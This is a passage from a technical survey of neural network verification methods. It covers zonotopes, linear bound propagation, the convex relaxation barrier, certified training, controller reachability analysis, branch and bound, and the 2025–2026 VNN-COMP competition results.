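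The guaranteed worst cases were up to ten times as large as those found by conventional methods. If the solver has closed the gap between its upper and lower bounds, a real input attains the guaranteed value, and the whole difference comes from inputs that the conventional search missed. Because the worst cases lay at the edges of the training range, Venzke and colleagues could reduce them by training on a wider range than the one they wanted the guarantee to cover.

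Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added the grid's equations to the training process, which can also lower the worst violations. Their guarantees apply to a simplified grid, because they used the DC version of the problem, which simplifies the physics to linear equations.

### Networks that compute with integers

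All these verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers. Many small devices instead run quantised networks, which store each number as an integer with a fixed number of binary digits after the point. With two such digits, numbers are stored in quarters, so 6.125 becomes 24 quarters, or 6. A requirement that the value be at least 6.1 would hold for the original number but fail for the stored one.

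*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) gives an example network with four inputs and one output. The output is 4.402 when computed with real numbers and 4.25 with 8-bit integers. The paper also gives a small network for which a property holds with real numbers but not with 8-bit integers.

Earlier verifiers for quantised networks used SMT solvers that represent each number as a string of bits, which is exact but slow. Mistry and colleagues encoded the same arithmetic as an integer program. For instance, rounding v down to a whole number k takes one integer variable and the conditions k ≤ v and v < k + 1. If v is always a multiple of ¼, the second condition can be written as v ≤ k + ¾, a non-strict inequality that the solver accepts. Results too large for the available bits are clipped to the largest value those bits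 can represent, which is also a piecewise-linear step.

On most benchmarks this method solved significantly more queries than the SMT methods. Where both succeeded, it took about a tenth of the time. The encoding reproduces the device's arithmetic bit for bit, but Mistry and colleagues solve it with Gurobi, whose tolerances can still affect the result.

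## Enclosing a network's outputs, from 2018

Exact verifiers can take hours on one query, so researchers also turned to abstract interpretation, which is faster but may leave the query undecided. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied it to networks of realistic size, including convolutional ones, in *AI2*, which they presented as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks. They wrote a transfer function for each type of layer.

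How much such an analyser can prove depends on the shape it uses. Polyhedra keep the relations between variables that boxes lose, but Yang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) that joining the two cases of a ReLU can then take exponential time and memory. AI2, whose experiments had already confirmed that polyhedra are impractical for large networks, used zonotopes as a compromise.

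### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents every variable as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns ε1, ε2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. Two variables whose formulas contain the same unknown depend on each other, and the formulas record how. Affine steps are exact because the analyser only has to add up coefficients.

Yang and colleagues give an example with four input points, (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The zonotope

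x1 = 1 − ½ε1 − ½ε3,
x2 = 1 + ½ε1 + ½ε2

contains all four. Suppose a network computes x1 + 2·x2 and x1 − x2 and then adds the results. On the four points the sum lies between 2 and 5. Intervals give −2 to 8. The zonotope gives 3 − ½ε1 + ½ε2 − ε3, which lies between 1 and 5.

A ReLU bends its input, and no formula of this kind can follow the bend. For an unstable ReLU whose argument z lies between l and u, the usual solution is a band between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its slope is λ = u/(u − l). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. In zonotope form this is

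h = λz + μ + μ·ε, with μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)),

where ε is a new unknown that belongs to this ReLU alone. For z between −2 and 2, it becomes h = z/2 + ½ + ½ε. At z = 0 the band allows any output from 0 to 1, although the real output is 0. At z = −2 it allows −1 to 0, including negative values that no ReLU produces.

In the running example, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, and the two ReLUs add ε3 and ε4:

h1 = ½ε1 + ½ε2 + ½ + ½ε3,
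h2 = ½ε1 − ½ε2 + ½ + ½ε4,
y = 1 + ε1 + ½ε3 + ½ε4.

The unknown ε2 cancels, and y lies between −1 and 3. Boxes gave 0 to 4, so the zonotope has a tighter upper bound but a looser lower bound, and neither method proves y ≤ 2.5.

If every ReLU is stable, the zonotope is exact. With x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, both ReLUs are active and the zonotope gives y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, while boxes give only y ≤ 3. Yang and colleagues gave any domain this property by storing a linear formula for each stable ReLU and introducing a new variable at each unstable one. They also passed the tighter bounds to Reluplex, which then ran faster.

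AI2 had used a general-purpose ReLU step that was slow and loose. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) designed steps for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh (another S-shaped function) that also account for rounding. Their tool, DeepZ, reached 97 percent verification accuracy for pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a network with 88,500 hidden units, taking 133 seconds on average. The ACAS Xu networks, by comparison, have 300 ReLUs each.

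### Two lines for each ReLU

The lower bound h ≥ αz holds for any slope α between 0 and 1, so the lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one. CROWN (Huan Zhang and others, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) choose α separately for each unit. DeepPoly also stores an interval for every unit. *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks*, which introduced DeepPoly, applies it to rotated images as well as to small changes to each pixel.

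To find an upper limit for an output, the analyser works backwards:

1. Write the output as a linear expression in the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each one that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
3. Replace each ReLU argument by its affine formula in the previous layer's outputs. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
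4. Set each input to whichever of its two limits makes the expression larger.

The lines depend on l and u, so the analyser first runs the same procedure on the earlier units. In the running example, both upper lines are h ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The integer program's relaxation gave the same value, and the proof is the same. That relaxation confines each ReLU to a triangle whose upper edge gives the bound h ≤ z/2 + 1. Maximising y pushes both ReLU outputs to this edge, so the lower edges don't affect the result. Adding the two upper-edge inequalities gives the sum that certified the linear program's bound.

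The methods can give different bounds when those bounds depend on the lower lines. A linear program uses both lower edges of the triangle, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and finds the best mixture of them. Backward substitution must fix one slope α per ReLU in advance. For the lower limit of y, α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, but α = 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. It can stop at any time, because every slope it tries gives a sound bound.

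This restriction lets the analyser compute bounds using only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, instead of solving a linear program for each bound. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, relies on such bounds without splitting into cases. It looks for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the main track, where the winner proved 1,982. That comparison understates what simple bounds can do, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the queries that CROWN could already prove.

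### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can improve these methods only up to a point. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and several other verifiers all enclose each nonlinear step separately in a convex region, based on the range of each argument. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as every region bounded by linear inequalities does. The smallest convex region that encloses a ReLU over a given range is the triangle, so none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program built from triangles. Salman and colleagues also proved that the same limit applies when taking the dual of the exact problem instead of the relaxed one, which some researchers had hoped would avoid it.

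They then measured how much a verifier would gain by reaching the limit. For each image, they solved linear programs for the lower and upper bounds on every hidden unit, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. The worst-case error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some permitted change.

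| Training | Largest pixel change | Error on unchanged images | Worst-case error, from integer programming | Upper bound from the full linear program | Upper bound from fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

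The first two rows give a range for the worst-case error because the integer-programming solver reached its one-hour limit on some images. Even so, in the second row, at least 27 percent of all test images were ones that the solver proved robust and the best possible triangle relaxation did not. That relaxation took far more computation than the fast bounds but improved on them by only about ten percentage points.

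Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest change an attack found that fooled the network with the largest change the linear program could prove harmless. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack's change was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the one proved harmless. This is weaker evidence, because it rests on ten images per dataset and a better attack might have fooled the network with a smaller change.

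### Bounding several units together

In the running example, the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, because they bound each ReLU separately. But the ReLUs' arguments, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, fill only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, whose corners are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum h1 + h2 is convex in z1 and z2, so it is largest at a corner, where it is either 2 or 0. A relaxation that treats the two ReLUs as a pair can therefore include h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which proves the property.

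| Enclosure | Lower limit of y | Upper limit of y |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 | 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 3 |
| DeepPoly or CROWN, with α = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear program with triangles | 0 | 3 |
| Both ReLUs as a pair | 0 | 2 |
| True range | 0 | 2 |

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also gets past the barrier, but it handles one unit at a time, using a tighter region than the triangle. The cut h1 ≤ 1 + x2 from the integer program illustrates how this is possible. It uses one of the unit's inputs separately, while the triangle uses only their sum. A fast verifier built on the tighter region outperformed the strongest method possible within the barrier.

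Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a case where the choice of group decides the result. The larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 is

max(x1, x2) = x2 + max(0, x1 − x2).

The triangle allows the ReLU to output up to (x1 − x2)/2 + ½, so the bound on the maximum is 1.5 instead of 1. The first multi-unit method, k-ReLU, handles up to k unstable units together, but it doesn't improve the bound here because only one unit is unstable. A relaxation that also covers the stable unit carrying x2 can include the constraint max(0, x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to exactly 1.

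No amount of grouping within a layer is enough for every network, however. Mao and colleagues prove this with a network on the square from −1 to 1:

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5),
u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),
f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

(Each absolute value takes two more ReLUs.) The true minimum of f is 1. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains both points also contains (1, 1), where f is 0, so a verifier that passes one convex region from layer to layer can't prove even that f ≥ 0.5. Multiplying the output by a constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

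Enclosing several layers at once helps only if the group covers the whole network. If each group can cover only a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99 percent, Mao and colleagues insert layers that do nothing between the two halves of such a network until no group spans both halves. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. They formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

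The obstacle comes more from the network's structure than from the function it computes. Every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. The proof builds this version by clipping the outputs at their true limits, so it does not yield a verifier, because those limits would have to be known already. It does show that this relaxation can be exact for functions where the triangle relaxation cannot, since an earlier result had shown that triangles never give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. The practical remedy is to split the problem into cases until the relaxation is exact on each. In the worst case, multi-unit bounds never need more cases than single-unit bounds and sometimes need exponentially fewer, although each bound takes longer to compute.

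### Training networks to have tight bounds

In the last row of Salman and colleagues' results, the fast bound of 18 percent is close to the true 14 percent. The developers of that network had trained it so that a verifier could prove properties of it. Such training can work even with boxes.

Interval bound propagation passes a box through the network during training. If the box entering a layer has centre c and half-widths r, the affine step with weights W and constants b gives a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. At the output, the training program takes the lower limit of the correct label's score and the upper limits of all the others, and adjusts the weights as if these were the network's real scores. If the correct label's lower limit is higher than every other label's upper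 limit, the network is provably robust for that image.

Training with boxes rewards weights that keep the box small. A network that computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 and adds them gets a box twice as wide as a network that computes 2·x1, although the two functions are identical. Boxes are loose on ordinary networks, but Salman and colleagues note that carefully tuned training with boxes had achieved the best verified accuracy at the time.

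Training with bounds lowers a network's accuracy on unchanged images, and the loss grows with the size of the permitted change. Salman and colleagues' two-layer digit classifiers, trained with linear bounds, misclassified 4 percent of unchanged images when trained for changes of up to 0.1, 16 percent for 0.2, 39 percent for 0.3 and 68 percent for 0.4.

Later methods weaken the demand. MTL-IBP (2024) trains on a weighted average of two losses, one from the box and one from adversarial examples, so the box does not have to prove everything. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train six image classifiers for the 2026 competition. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues give these figures:

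| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
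| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95 percent of these photographs correctly. The first network is thus over ten percentage points less accurate, and there is still no proof for a third of the images.

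The wide network in the second row is more accurate than the first but has lower certified accuracy, which depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wide network may still be the more robust of the two. If all its undecided images were robust, the total would be 74.6 percent, against at most 72.6 percent for the first network.

These figures come from α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, rather than from simple bounds. α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and had up to 1,000 seconds per image. Training with a looser loss recovers some accuracy but leaves more work for the verifier.

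### Controllers in a feedback loop

Proving that an aircraft avoids a collision requires covering the whole encounter, not just one network output, because each output changes the situation in which the network makes its next decision. A tool first encloses all the states the system may start in and passes this set through the network to enclose the possible control signals. It then encloses the physical system's possible motion until the next control update. The resulting set is the starting point for the next round.

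Any false states in the enclosure also go into the next round, so errors can compound. Take a system whose state x doubles at each step unless a controller intervenes: x becomes 2x + u. The controller is a network with two ReLUs,

u = 1.5·max(0, −x) − 1.5·max(0, x),

which equals −1.5x. The true state therefore halves at every step. Suppose the tool knows that x lies between −r and r. A box forgets that u always opposes x, so it allows the two to add up, and the next range is 3.5 times as wide. A zonotope keeps the relation, but each ReLU contributes an error term of its own, and the range still grows by a quarter.

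| Enclosure | Change in width per step | Limit on \|x\| after 10 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | × 3.5 | about 276,000 |
| Zonotope | × 1.25 | 9.3 |
| Separate lines, with α = 5/6 | × 0.75 | 0.056 |
| True behaviour | × 0.5 | 0.001 |

Analysis with boxes or zonotopes suggests that the system may be unstable, whereas analysis with separate lines of a well-chosen slope proves that it settles. A moderate error in a single pass can determine the result when the tool repeats that pass.

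*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 systems of this kind. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units. The table leaves out the fourth tool, immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance after the car ahead brakes | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
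| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Robot navigation, controller trained on sets of states | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking: stay below a speed limit | unknown | no result | unknown |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the first was trained on whole sets of states at a time, as in interval bound propagation. CORA verified it in less than a hundredth of the time it needed for the second, ordinary controller. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 25 parts for the first controller and 640 for the second.

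No tool has solved the docking problem. Simulations look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, a nonlinear condition that varies with distance. The width of the starting set also matters, since JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities. Another hard case is a cart that balances a pole and updates its control signal every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds to be verified. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent updates make the enclosure looser. CORA succeeded only after shrinking every starting range to 40 percent of its width.

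Analysing the loop can also reveal failures that checking single outputs would miss. VerticalCAS, a relative of the ACAS Xu networks, advises a pilot every second on how fast to climb or descend. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the aircraft stays out of the near-collision zone for two of the four initial climb rates. They found violations for the other two. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, only one of the four is safe.

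These verdicts hold for the system as modelled. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation because it models control as continuous, while the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification.

### Searching for better transfer functions

People have designed most transfer functions by hand, for one operation and one domain at a time. In *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026) instead construct a family of sound results for a given operation, described by a few parameters, and improve the parameters by following a gradient. The user decides how many steps this search may take, and stopping early makes the result less precise but still sound. α-CROWN tunes the slope of a ReLU's lower line in much the same way.

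One of their examples is a loop that adds y to x, increases y by 1, and then subtracts y from x, so that x falls by 1 on each pass. At the subtraction, an analysis with octagons has already derived x − y ≤ −1, so the new x is at most −1. ELINA, a leading library of hand-written transfer functions, ignores this relation to save time and uses only the separate ranges of x and y. The resulting bound, that the new x is at most 9, is too weak to prove that x never rises above 0.

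In a second example, the program starts with x = 30 and y = 10 and repeatedly adds y to x and then doubles y. The difference x − y is 20 after each repetition. Octagons can express this, but analyzing the lines separately loses it, even with the most precise transfer function for each, because the first line changes the difference and only the second restores it. Gomber and colleagues merge the two lines and search for a result for the pair. On three domains from program analysis (octagons, polyhedra and a simpler relative of octagons), their method found the most precise invariants up to 3.2 times as fast as existing methods.

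## Merger in branch and bound, and the competition record, 2018 to 2026

The leading verifiers now combine fast enclosures with exact search. When an enclosure is too loose to settle the property, they split the problem into cases and enclose each case separately. This is the branch and bound method Land and Doig published in 1960, with a faster way of computing the bounds.

### One search with interchangeable parts

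*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, which Rudy Bunel and others published in its final form in 2018, describes the earlier verifiers as versions of one algorithm. It first reduces the property to a single number that must never be negative. In the running example, that number is 2.5 − y. The algorithm keeps a list of open cases, which at the start contains only the whole input set, and repeats four steps:

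1. Take a case from the list. If the list is empty, the verdict is unsat.
2. Compute a lower bound on the number over this case. If the bound is not negative, discard the case.
3. Run the network on an input from the case. If the number is negative there, the verdict is sat.
4. Otherwise split the case and put both parts on the list.

The earlier verifiers fit this scheme but fill in the steps differently.

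| Verifier | Source of the bounds | What it splits | When it discards a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | limits tightened during the simplex search | a ReLU that has needed five repairs | the linear constraints have no solution |
| Planet | triangles computed before the search | a ReLU chosen by the Boolean solver | the linear program has no solution, or a learned clause forbids the case |
| Integer programming | linear relaxation with 0/1 variables | a 0/1 variable with a fractional value | the relaxed bound excludes a violation |

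One can therefore combine the bounds of one verifier with the splitting rule of another. The following search on the running example splits on ReLU states, as an integer program does, but gets its bounds from backward substitution. For a ReLU whose state is still undecided, the substitution uses the upper line, h ≤ z/2 + 1.

| Case | Bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing fixed | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on the first ReLU |
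| first inactive | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | discard |
| first active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split on the second ReLU |
| first active, second inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | discard |
| both active | 2·x1 | 2 | discard |

The three discarded cases cover the whole square, so y ≤ 2.5 holds. The integer program got the same values from five linear programs. Here, computing each value takes a substitution and evaluating the result at one corner of the square, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once.

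Planet kept one approximation of the network throughout its search, whereas the branch-and-bound methods in the *Unified View* rebuild the approximation for every case. This matters most when the verifier splits the input ranges instead of the ReLU states. With the original upper lines, the bound is x1 + 2 everywhere, so any box that contains x1 = 1 has a bound of 3, however small the box is. If the verifier recomputes the lines, three boxes are enough:

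| Range of x1 | Bound on y with new lines |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

It also matters which input is split. Halving the range of x2 first would give a bound of 2.67 on both halves and settle neither, while halving the range of x1 settles one half immediately. One of the methods in the *Unified View* therefore computes a quick bound for every possible split before choosing one.

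Splitting inputs works for an aircraft network with five inputs but not for images with thousands of pixels. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, added a rule for splitting on ReLU states. They report that it handles convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods frequently failed.

### The parts of α,β-CROWN

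α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, won the annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues print the team's description of it, and most of its parts have a close relative in one of the three older traditions.

| Part | What it does | Closest relative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bound propagation (CROWN) | bounds each case by matrix multiplication | abstract interpretation |
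| Adjustable slopes (α) | tightens those bounds by gradient ascent | linear programming |
| Multipliers for splits (β) | bring the condition that defines a case into its bound | the weights in a dual bound |
| Cutting planes (GCP-CROWN and BICCOS) | exclude false solutions | integer programming |
| Clip-and-Verify | removes inputs that cannot violate the property | propagation in constraint solving |
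| Fallback for small networks | passes the problem to Gurobi | integer programming |

The multipliers solve a problem that bound propagation has with splits. Fixing a ReLU as inactive also restricts the inputs to those for which its argument is at most 0, but substitution ends by choosing a corner of the original box, and that corner may lie outside the case. Suppose the running example had a second output, w = y + x2, and the search needed a bound on w where the first ReLU is inactive. Substitution gives

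w ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1,

which reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1). But x1 + x2 is 2 there, so the first ReLU would be active. Within the case x1 + x2 is at most 0, so subtracting any nonnegative multiple of it from the right side keeps the inequality true:

w ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − β(x1 + x2).

With β = ½, the input terms cancel and the bound is 1, which w attains at (1, −1). Both β = 0 and β = 1 give a bound of 2. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for a good one. Without such multipliers, branch and bound could fix every ReLU as active or inactive and still reach no verdict.

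Cuts, such as the two that make branching unnecessary in the running example, enter the bounds in the same way, each with its own multiplier. BICCOS derives its cuts from cases that the search has already settled. For example, once the search has excluded "first active, second inactive", the inequality d1 ≤ d2 on the 0/1 variables forbids that combination in every remaining case. A clause-learning solver would record the same fact as ¬d1 ∨ d2.

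The team added Clip-and-Verify in 2025. It uses the same kind of backward reasoning that Planet can use to prove the running example. The verifier computes a first bound, uses it to find which inputs could still violate the property, and cuts away the rest. Clip-and-Verify does this on the cases within the search, whereas Planet does it before its search. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team reports that Clip-and-Verify cut problem size and running time by over half on neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles down.

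α,β-CROWN is not limited to ReLUs. Its library bounds sigmoid and trigonometric functions, pooling layers and transformers, and a component called GenBaB extends the splitting to such functions.

### Clause learning and zonotopes in the same search

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises its search like an SMT solver. A Boolean solver guesses ReLU states, and in place of the usual arithmetic solver, a second component bounds the network's outputs to check whether a violation is still possible. In the running example, the Boolean solver might first guess that the first ReLU is inactive. The upper bound of 2 contradicts y > 2.5, so the first ReLU must be active. Guessing that the second is inactive also leads to a contradiction, so it must be active too. With both ReLUs active, the bound is again 2 and there is no guess left to undo, so the verdict is unsat.

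On two ReLUs this takes the same steps as the tree above. A learned clause can save work in a larger network, where the same harmful combination of states would otherwise recur in many branches. The competition gives little evidence of how much work it saves. The benchmark that should suit clause learning best turns 100 random 3-SAT problems, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks. NeuralSAT decided all 100, but so did α,β-CROWN and two other tools.

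PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, starts from abstract interpretation. It encloses outputs with several kinds of zonotope, and splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. Because zonotopes record how values depend on each other, PyRAT can also compare two runs of a network. Suppose f(x) = 2x, x lies between 0 and 1, and the property is that f(x + 0.1) is greater than f(x). Separate intervals for the two outputs are [0.2, 2.2] and [0, 2], so the difference could be as low as −1.8. A zonotope expresses both outputs in terms of the same unknown, so the difference is exactly 0.2.

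The new version of the query language can express such comparisons directly because it can describe several runs of a network in one query, which the old version could not do. One benchmark written in the new version has 50 queries that test whether an ACAS Xu network is monotonic, meaning its output always moves in one direction as an input grows. All 50 queries had counterexamples, and PyRAT was one of four tools that found one for each query.

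### The 2026 results

Each query in the competition combines a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an undecided query earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 queries the same weight as one with 1,080. Tools get no extra points for speed. Teams choose among three cloud machines of equal cost, and most choose one with a graphics processor.

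The regular track consisted of 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries in total. Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools, including these five:

| Tool | Score, of 2,400 | Queries decided | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
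| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it, partly because penalties wiped out its score on two benchmarks.

SuperSimple, the deliberately simple baseline, found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. At least on these networks, a state-of-the-art verifier therefore gives a large advantage to practitioners who want guarantees but little to those who only want to find faults.

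The totals make the problems look somewhat easier than they are. Almost a third of the queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have a single layer of 128 ReLUs. Without it, SuperSimple's share of decided queries falls from 46 to 32 percent, and the winner's from 94 to 91 percent.

The participants also vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, and from several of those seven it had removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove.

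### Measuring progress from year to year

In 2025 α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 under the stricter of two rules for accepting counterexamples. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The winner got about 98 percent of the available points in both years. This percentage doesn't measure progress, because scores are relative to the best tool and would stay the same if every verifier improved equally. The number of queries the winner decided rose from 2,575 to 3,164, but the regular track also grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Kaulen and colleagues suggested adding benchmarks designed to track progress, and the 2026 organisers repeated the suggestion.

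Results on the ACAS Xu networks can be compared across years because the ten properties have not changed since 2017. Reluplex took 110 hours on the first property and left four of the 45 networks undecided. In 2026 PyRAT proved it for all 45, in less than three seconds each, excluding startup time. PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the time limit of just under two minutes. Newer hardware explains part of the speedup but is unlikely to explain all of it.

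Success on old benchmarks can also hide weaknesses. The Relusplitter benchmark takes networks from earlier competitions and rewrites them so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. For example, a value z between 1 and 3 can pass through a ReLU unchanged, and that ReLU is stable. But z also equals

2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

in which both ReLUs are unstable. On 120 queries, about a sixth of them in their original form, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided everything, NeuralSAT 108 and PyRAT 94. SuperSimple decided 52.

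### A verifier written by a coding agent

Vibecheck, the runner-up, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, integer programming and adjustable slopes with star sets, which are enclosures that attach linear constraints to shared unknowns. The only component its developers describe as possibly new is a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

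It decided only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research by a large team. It also did much better than the same Stony Brook group's older verifier, nnenum, which decided 1,378 queries. However, nnenum entered only 13 benchmarks and does not use a graphics processor.

This is strong evidence that experts can now rebuild a state-of-the-art verifier quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence about what a coding agent could do without them. Bak had worked on verifiers for years and is one of the competition's organisers. The methods that Vibecheck combines were already in the literature. Most of the benchmarks were public, so the developers could measure whether each change helped. The result also reflects engineering more than new ways of proving properties.

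The organisers found one incorrect verdict from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. That is reassuring for AI-written code such as Vibecheck's, although the organisers cannot reliably detect wrong proofs.

### Different verifiers solve different queries

A single ranking suggests that users need only the winner. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested this on a larger collection of image classifiers than any competition had used. The study covered 79 networks, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with 100 robustness queries for each. Eight complete verifiers ran with their default settings, for up to an hour per query. Three of them use graphics processors, and on ReLU networks without pooling they decided the following numbers of queries, out of 2,500 for each kind of image:

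| Verifier | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |

Different tools did best on digits and on photographs. On photographs, BaDNB decided 250 queries that neither of the other two tools could. Running two tools can also be better than giving one of them more time. Neurify and VeriNet, which run on CPUs, decided 915 and 841 photograph queries with an hour each, but together they decided 963 with half an hour each.

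Some of these differences come from gaps in software support, not from the quality of the reasoning. Each of the five tools for ordinary processors returned an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 photograph queries, mostly because of the network's structure. BaDNB's low result on digits also came mainly from unsupported structures and other technical failures.

König tested versions from about 2022. Results from that year's competition, where developers could adapt their tools to each benchmark, differ from König's test results. König found that α,β-CROWN almost completely dominated the other verifiers that run on graphics processors. Even there, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, used only ordinary processors and decided 36 image queries that no other tool did.

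By 2026 the leading tools had adopted many of each other's techniques. α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck had the top score, alone or tied, on 29 of the 30 benchmarks in the regular and extended tracks. A user with an unusual network and no time to tune settings works under conditions closer to König's than to the competition's, and so has more reason to try several verifiers.

### How large a network can be

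The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN decided all 18 queries about it. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, however, as the results of two strong verifiers show:

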